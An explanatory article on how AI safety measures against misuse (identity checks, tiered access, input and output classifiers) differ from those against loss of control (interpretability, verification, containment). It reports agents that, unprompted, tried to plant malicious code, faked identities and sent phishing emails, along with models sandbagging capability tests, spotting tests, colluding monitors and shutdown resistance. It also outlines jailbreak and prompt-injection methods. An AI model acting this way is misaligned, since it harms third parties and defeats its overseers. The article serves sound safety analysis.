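# Which AI safety measures address misuse and which address loss of control

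## Misuse and loss of control: two hazards with different adversaries

AI safety measures are methods developers use to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work concerns two hazards. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it.

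Developers use different measures against misuse and loss of control. Against misuse, companies check who their customers are, reserve risky capabilities for customers they have vetted, and filter the inputs and outputs of a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system). Against loss of control, researchers work on interpretability (working out what a model is computing from its internal activity), formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement), and containment (limiting what a model can reach or affect and being able to stop it). It is less clear how far this division holds. A filter that blocks a criminal's request for malware might also catch malware that a model writes unprompted, or might miss it because it monitors the wrong part of the system. Whether a measure works against both hazards depends largely on which adversary its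 designers had in mind.

Cyberattacks provide real examples of both hazards. In 2025, attackers used a model from the US company Anthropic to carry out a largely automated set of cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites the company's own account of the episode. The attacks were misuse because people chose the goal, even though the model did much of the work.

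In July 2026, AI models acted against real people and organisations without anyone telling them to. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models working as agents, meaning that they carried out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running without its usual filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and made up online identities to win approval for it. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that an Anthropic agent also sent phishing emails to real developers, "all without human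 instruction".

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on how much weight we give the second half of the definition. The agents acted against the intentions of the people running them, who wanted them to solve an exercise, not attack strangers. But the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and it asked readers to treat the episode with "caution and nuance". The incident is a clear case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. Misalignment is the main cause of loss of control, and it can occur on a much larger scale, as in the same month's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

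### Sorting risks by who has bad intent

Malicious code does the same damage whoever wanted it there, but the defender has to look in different places depending on who that was. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of advanced AI into four areas.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Mistakes have no adversary. An agent that runs a power grid may overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions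 among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a wide sense. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, even when the system cannot put that reason into words. It is enough that researchers could in principle train a probe, a small classifier, to detect that reason from the system's internal activity. If the reason lies outside the system and its training, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a system that tells a usually funny joke about death to a user at a funeral, when nobody had told the system about the funeral.

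If misalignment is a property of the model, as this definition implies, researchers can look for it by examining the model, at least for particular inputs. They cannot find misuse that way. An account of the weak points in a country's defences against biological attack may help a health ministry or an attacker, and researchers cannot tell from the model which of them is asking.

The DeepMind team sorts risks by intent rather than by subject so that the risks in each group call for similar remedies. Cyberattack would make a poor group, since it includes both the Anthropic case and the British one. The developer's task against a malicious user is to keep dangerous capabilities out of the user's reach, but this makes no sense against a misaligned model, which already has them. The team therefore borrows from computer security and treats the model as an "untrusted insider", like a bank employee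 who has the keys and may be stealing.

Red teams, people whose job is to break a system's defences, test for the two hazards differently. For misuse, they pose as malicious customers and try to get the model to help them cause harm. For misalignment, they train or prompt the model to attempt harm, then observe how far it gets past the safeguards. The DeepMind team's plan excludes mistakes, which call for ordinary safety engineering such as testing and staged release, and structural risks, which often need new norms or institutions.

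The four areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run and alter the model. Such a theft would involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues recommend combining the measures from each area in these cases, and they leave to future work whether such cases need measures of their own. This is a sensible default, but it assumes that each set of measures keeps working while the other adversary is active. For example, an identity check would still have to stop an accomplice whom the model has coached.

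### Loss of control as a malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report synthesises research with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its use of "systemic risks" differs from that in the EU's AI Act. Malfunctions are failures to operate as the developer or user intended. They include loss of control as well as failures of reliability, such as invented legal citations and faulty code. The category therefore combines what the DeepMind team separates into mistakes and misalignment.

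The threshold for loss of control is also higher. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The British incident falls well short of that. They name three conditions that would have to come together:

- The system has the capabilities to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers.
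- It has a propensity to use them in that way.
- People deploy it where it has the opportunity. What matters is how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing has openings for copying itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Propensity is the least intuitive of these, since nobody sets out to build a disobedient model. A model can become disobedient because its training goal was flawed. In an experiment the report cites, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

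In February 2026 the report's assessment was that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July, Casper and Mindermann repeated that judgement but also listed growing evidence for individual components of loss of control, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown.

For loss of control, the DeepMind label of an adversary seems to describe the engineering problem better than the word malfunction does. Calling it a malfunction suggests that better training and more testing will remove the fault, which works for a component that fails in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But Bengio and colleagues themselves report that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions.

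Classifying the hazards by adversary misses some cases, however, because people can also cause loss of control. Someone who is malicious, or who believes AI should be free of human control, might direct a system to escape oversight. Casper and Mindermann include the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents in their account of loss of control, and point to existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They also include AI systems gradually gaining economic and political influence. The international report describes a related idea, passive loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for its decisions until human control has worn away. This kind may involve no adversary. Interpretability, formal verification and containment address the active kind, in which a system works against the people who oversee it.

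### From a request to an answer or an action

Following a single request shows where each measure acts. Suppose a customer sends a request over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The provider does not share the model's weights.

A provider may verify a customer's identity before granting access, a check also called "know your customer". Under tiered access, the provider gives riskier capabilities only to users it has vetted for them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a guide to industry practice from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of verified medical researchers who receive a version of a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, so that they can work on vaccines.

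The provider may then run the request through a classifier, a separate model that scores a request, an answer or an action as harmful or harmless. A simple classifier is a language model instructed to flag text that contains harmful content. More elaborate ones are trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text. Depending on the score, the provider can block the exchange, end the session or send the case to a human reviewer.

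A request that passes reaches the model, where the next safeguard should be refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Here the developer relies on the model itself to enforce the rule, unlike in the earlier checks. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help that its training or filters should have withheld. Bengio and colleagues list requests in Morse code or in languages that are rare in the training data, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations.

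The developer can inspect the model while it works on its reply. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, so it may detect a problem even when both the request and the answer look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum considers this particularly useful against misalignment. An automated monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act.

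An answer passes through an output filter before returning to the customer, while an agent's action ideally runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to networks and files. Permission rules may also require a person to approve code before it runs, or require the agent to stop after a set time. The model uses the result of the action to choose its next step, and this cycle can repeat many times without further input from the customer.

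As an agent works, much of the text that enters the model comes from files, web pages and its own earlier output. An outsider can exploit this with a prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or database. An agent that reads them may start to act against its user's wishes. The adversary in this case is the outsider, while the user is honest and the model has no hostile aim of its own.

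Formal verification has no fixed place on this path, because engineers do the proofs beforehand. They begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and a proof can show only that the system meets it. Casper and Mindermann distinguish this verification from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's actual needs. According to Bengio and colleagues, such proofs also assume that the system will operate under the conditions in which engineers tested it, and the methods do not yet scale to large models. The conventional software around a model, such as the code that enforces a sandbox, is easier to verify.

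The Frontier Model Forum lists both user verification and sandboxing under "access control", and the DeepMind team also uses the term for limits on both customers and models. In the table, access control refers only to limits on users, and limits on the model count as containment.

| Measure | Assumed adversary | Place of action | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The user | At the account, before the first request | Identity says something about intent; a banned person cannot return under another name; the account is the only way to the model |
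| Access control (tiered access) | The user, until vetted | Between the account and the model's riskier capabilities | The provider can separate risky capabilities from ordinary ones; vetted users stay honest and protect their logins |
| Output filtering, usually together with input filtering | The user | On the text that enters and leaves the model | Harm is visible in the text that the classifier sees; disguise and splitting do not defeat it; all traffic passes through it |
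| Interpretability | The model | Inside the model, during use or in an audit | Harmful aims leave a recognisable trace in internal activity; methods that work on known examples also work on new ones |
| Formal verification | The model, or faults in the software around it | Before use, on the model or on that software | The specification captures the harm in question; real conditions match the proof's assumptions; the system is small enough to prove things about |
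| Containment | The model | Between the model and its tools, networks and files | The sandbox has no exit, including through people whom the model can persuade; someone notices trouble in time and can stop the system |

The measures against each hazard also depend on trusting some other party. Identity checks, access control and filters assume that the model is not itself trying to help the attacker get past them. Interpretability and containment depend on operators who want to keep the model in check, since whoever runs a sandbox can also let the model out.

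Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where there is no account to check and no filter unless they install one. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it by retraining the model.

Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, including models it never releases, raises the opposite difficulty. The weights stay inside the company and the users are employees, so identity checks would exclude almost no one. The remaining question is whether the model and the software around it, which increasingly includes other models, can be trusted. Casper and Mindermann note that leading developers now use AI to oversee AI internally, even in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight. Shah and colleagues had already identified collusion as the danger in this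 arrangement: a misaligned monitor may deliberately fail to report what it detects.

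## Filtering requests and answers

Refusal training, classifiers and later reviews of flagged accounts all rely on the text of a conversation, so a provider can apply them to millions of users without knowing anything about them. For the same reason, these measures work poorly on requests that look the same whether a researcher or a criminal sends them.

### From refusal to account review

Developers begin with refusal training, before they release the model. After initial training on very large amounts of text, a model has broad abilities but no safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to add them, which developers usually combine. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of several answers they prefer,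 and further training rewards the model for similar answers. In the third method, an AI system gives the feedback, following a written set of principles. This is easier to do on a large scale than collecting feedback from people.

Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, that refusal training can also make a model turn down harmless requests. Its more serious weakness is that it changes the model's behavior without removing its dangerous knowledge, which is why a jailbreak can still get a dangerous answer. According to the Forum, retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo its refusals.

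OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, but users still jailbroke it within 24 hours of its release, Clifford reports. Models have improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which the classifiers around the model would have to catch. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary, so that it declines a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

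The input classifier, which checks requests, can also catch text an attacker wrote to get around the later filters. The output classifier checks the answer, which often shows more clearly than the request what the user is getting. Language models write one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and users usually watch the answer appear, so if the classifier waited for the end, the user would already have read everything. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) therefore used a streaming output classifier, which scores the answer as it grows and can cut it off midway.

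Unfinished answers are harder to judge than finished ones. A dangerous answer may open the same way as a harmless one, and the training data labels only the whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained their fastest classifier to give most weight to the passages it rated most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word would not cut off an answer.

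When a classifier blocks a request, the user may still get a reply. For example, when a biology request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic passes it to a less capable model.

Other checks take place after the conversation. If an account repeatedly sets off the filters, the provider can warn the user, temporarily restrict their access or ban them. Review can also reveal patterns that no single message shows, if the provider still has the messages. The commentator Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users must allow Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days. This reduces users' privacy, although Clifford points out that companies can compile reports on broad patterns of misuse without having staff read individual users' data.

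### How a classifier learns and where its threshold sits

People or a language model can label a classifier's training examples as harmful or harmless. Training then adjusts the classifier until it tends to give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores.

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so developers need another source of training examples. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing which kinds of content are harmful and which are permissible, and generated training examples from it. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

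The developer must then choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. One way to set it is to decide first how many refusals are tolerable. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of them. Because the refusal rates were equal, they could compare the classifiers by how many attacks each stopped.

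For Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, the company accepted many more false alarms. Anthropic trained the model's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, offers far more to attackers than to defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use includes writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Criminals do this, but so do security professionals whom a company has hired to test its defences. Anthropic aims to block this too.
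- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tends to help defenders. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use, such as fixing a known flaw, should pass, though the classifiers sometimes block it by accident.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Anthropic said it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch because classifiers make mistakes and users can trick them. In its launch announcement, the company conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Zvi wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later moved the boundary of its biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it.

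### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers paired an input classifier with a streaming output classifier. Anthropic red-teamed it for thousands of hours, and it resisted universal jailbreaks well. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. These jailbreaks matter most because a weapons project raises many questions, and an attacker who has one does not need a new strategy for each question. But the system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use in a commercial product.

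Cunningham and colleagues then attacked this design again and built three replacements. They gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many items as an answer from an unguarded model. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

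The old design's output classifier scored the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that look harmless until a reader knows what they respond to. The first replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. The second replacement was cheaper because it used two stages. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the decision. Because the small classifier never refused anything by itself, the team could set its threshold low enough to flag nearly all known attacks.

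In the final system, an activation probe screens traffic first. It needs almost no extra compute because it reuses computations that the guarded model already performs. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
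|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the saving in computing power. If the old design still added 23% to the computing power needed to run a model, the final system would add less than 1%. The new design explains only part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, because the old design, as the team rebuilt it for these tests, already had a rate of only 0.073%.

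The evidence on robustness is thinner. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. One vulnerability is very little data for estimating a rate. If the final system had been as weak as the old design, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, but they would still have had a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming independent attempts. The zeros in the table also apply only to people in the paid testing programme. Expert attackers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

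### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

Outside testers have found universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems. UK AISI found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

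The improvement was uneven. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Companies had strengthened safeguards against the misuse that worried them most and left others weak. Davies also said that some providers' latest models took around 30 minutes to break, while others' took around five hours. Differences in general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Safeguards therefore seem to improve because companies invest in them, and we should not expect a model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

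In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak may now overstate the protection. In May the institute published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the testers found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step agentic tasks.

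Fable 5 did better in testing before its release. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have broken the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

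Disputes about jailbreaks are hard to settle while people define the word differently. Anthropic's testers had to get answers to eight fixed questions, whereas UK AISI looks for techniques that work across a range of harmful categories. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, and hopes companies and governments will adopt a common standard.

Comparisons between models are more reliable when one group tests them all with the same tools. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measuring the effort needed to break each model in dollars instead of hours. The cost of breaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold between companies. The two weakest models were xAI's Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks at about $58 each, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 at about $278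 each. The tests used a representative sample of jailbreaks, and FAR.AI warns that a model that meets its minimum standard may still be insecure.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Even without a jailbreak, a filter that looks accurate in testing will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day, it catches 9.5 dangerous requests and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

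The share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. In the example, p is one in a million, so f matters far more than s. Catching every dangerous request would add half a catch a day but would not reduce the 10,000 false alarms. For half of all flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in a million.

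The consequences depend on what the provider does with a flag. If it only blocks the request, 10,000 people a day get an unhelpful reply, which is tolerable because blocking also stops nine or ten dangerous requests. If an employee spends five minutes on each flag, the provider needs more than 800 hours of work a day, or about 100 full-time reviewers. If the provider automatically bans customers after one flag, it will ban thousands of innocent people every day. A single flag is therefore enough to justify a mild response, but the provider needs more evidence for a severe one.

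A second filter can supply some of that evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would leave about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms and nine of the dangerous requests. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be correct. Real filters do less well because they tend to be wrong about the same requests, especially when they were trained on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers, which helps explain why the pair with the probe stopped more attacks.

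The example also overstates how well the filter stops some attackers. The 95% catch rate is an average over dangerous requests, but an attacker with a working universal jailbreak gets through nearly every time.

### What the text does not show

Even a filter that interpreted every word correctly would make some errors, because much dangerous knowledge is dual-use. The same facts about pathogens can help both vaccine developers and attackers. A filter that blocked the whole subject would withhold those facts from the researchers who make up most of its users.

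Professional security testers break into clients' networks with permission, using the same methods as criminals, so the same request can serve legitimate work or a crime. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request is not enough to distinguish them, because a criminal can claim to be a tester. For Fable 5, the company decided to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", which requires vetting users.

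Anthropic decides whether its models should help find a security flaw based on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Finding flaws is essential to defence, so the company wants to allow it where other widely available models could find the same flaw. It aims to block the discovery of complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. The right decision therefore changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed it then would have given attackers something new, but every security scanner now detects it, so the same answer would no longer help them. Developers therefore have to keep revising their classifiers, even if neither the model nor the requests change.

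A classifier that reads the whole conversation may recognise a harmful project that an attacker has split into ordinary-looking parts, but not if the parts arrive in separate conversations. OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover context across conversations. It must still identify those users first, and it can connect only what it can trace to the same person. If someone spreads the work over several accounts or providers, each provider may see too little of it to become suspicious.

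### Raising the attacker's cost

The usual reply to these objections is that a filter can be useful without stopping every attacker, as long as it makes misuse hard enough that fewer people attempt it or succeed. An attacker who needs 30 hours and expert skill may give up, or may fail so often that the provider notices and closes the account. Even a successful jailbreak may not work for long, since OpenAI keeps a team on call around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks and tests its models against known ones.

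Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters to Claude Opus 4, then tested it on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive bad advice without knowing it. However, the size of the drop depended on the attack, and attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy the least.

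The argument that filters make misuse harder applies best to a person acting alone. It is weaker when one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, since others can then use it with almost no effort. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by scoring a jailbreak partly on how easily others can obtain it. A technique that needed months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester keeps confidential, scores zero on this measure, while a public one gets full marks. The scale also scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how much effort it takes to turn into an attack.

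Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. If one company's filters cost thousands of dollars to beat and another's cost $58, a sensible attacker will choose the second company's model whenever it is good enough for the job. Open-weight models are another option, and Davies reported that they were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Strong filters at a single company therefore offer real protection only for abilities that attackers cannot find in a less protected model. Those abilities are likely to appear first in the most capable new models.

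### Anthropic's hold on new frontier models

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for its next releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

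The hold on releases is separate from the six-week delay in Johnson's headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that the delay concerns the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January. The hold depends on the quality of the classifiers and has no announced end date. Existing products remain on sale, including Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

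Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company alone decides when it has met its own standard. The criticism is fair, and attack tests by outside groups would partly answer it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* already treats pre-release evaluations as a safeguard that should inform both release conditions and filter design. Still, the decision had a commercial cost, and it bears out Clifford's prediction, made when GPT-4 was the leading model, that the reliability of misuse prevention could eventually become the bottleneck to releasing more capable models.

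Withholding a model from general release keeps it away from malicious customers, but employees can still use it. Anthropic separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

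## Checking identity and granting access in tiers

A filter cannot tell a penetration tester from a criminal when both type the same request, so providers also check users' identities to help decide whom to trust with risky capabilities. These checks also make it harder for banned users to return under another name, and much of a filter's value against a persistent attacker depends on keeping them out.

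### Bans and the price of a new identity

If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each jailbreak attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

Now suppose the provider bans the account after half of all failed attempts. The attacker gets another try only if an attempt fails (99%) and the provider does not ban the account (50%), which happens 49.5% of the time. The chance that the account ever succeeds is therefore 0.01 / (1 − 0.495), or about 2%. The bans cut the attacker's chances from 63% to 2% without any improvement to the filter.

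But that 2% applies to one identity, and the attacker may have more. Each identity lasts about two attempts on average, so fifty identities give the attacker roughly 100 attempts, and the chance of success returns to 63%.

Catching more of the failures helps less than we might expect. If the provider banned the account after 90% of failed attempts, the attacker would need about 90 identities for the same odds, and banning it after every failure would raise that only to 100. Making each identity harder to get has no such limit. Fifty email addresses cost almost nothing, while fifty passports with matching faces require fifty accomplices or a skilled forger.

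The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the provider overlooks a success, and that one success is enough. The last assumption is too pessimistic for a project that needs many answers. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a would-be bioterrorist who needs 100 answers from a model. If monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each harmful request, the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching this person before they finish. Staff would have to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests.

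Redwood Research's plan includes a passport check, both to make second accounts hard to get and to allow prosecution. Without it, an attacker could send one question from each of 100 accounts, lose about five accounts and continue with the rest. Even with the check, if 200 people each tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one finished. The plan's response to a wave of attempts is to close the service or greatly strengthen its monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations.

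### What providers ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to complete verification before using its advanced models through the API, the interface that connects customers' software to a model. At the time, one identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), so a person with a single passport could have verified about four organisations a year. OpenAI's present terms, in *API Organization Verification*, allow each person to verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to a block.

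The applicant needs an original government document with a photograph, and OpenAI may ask for a selfie to compare with it. OpenAI does not accept scans, screenshots or digital licences. A business gives its legal name, its address and, if asked, a registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. OpenAI may also ask what the business does or how it intends to use the product.

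Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona Identities, to check users' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to decide an appeal. Applicants for Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme must also have a paid plan or an account with billing set up. A payment gives the provider another way to trace a customer, though criminals can use stolen cards.

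An applicant's stated purpose is the hardest item to verify, so Anthropic asks for third-party evidence for its higher tiers. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm can show a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months. An attacker could fake some of this, but would have to register a firm at least a year in advance.

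Anthropic has less evidence about an applicant's own security. Organisations that want the higher tiers must attest that they carry out background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. This promise gives Anthropic grounds to remove a careless customer later but does little to help it identify one in advance.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, the company said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The scheme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

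Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, when many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates across leading models. How much a tier changes what a model will do depends on the task. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% under Blue, which removed the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95.0%.

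Blue made so little difference because Sol's refusal training was still in place. The filters around the model added almost nothing for the riskiest requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model to serve professionals who are hired to attack systems. Blue is meant for less risky work that the filters also interrupt, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in.

OpenAI has since narrowed what Blue unlocks. According to OpenAI's current terms, its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue and refuse fewer requests only under Red. Even Red customers need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, and they can reach it through the API only from approved network addresses. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red.

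After approval, an administrator must still enable the reduced safeguards for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch them on. These steps limit the damage if an employee's ordinary session goes wrong. Customers may not share this access outside their organisation.

### From Project Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic began with a much smaller group that it chose itself. In April 2026 it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

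Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

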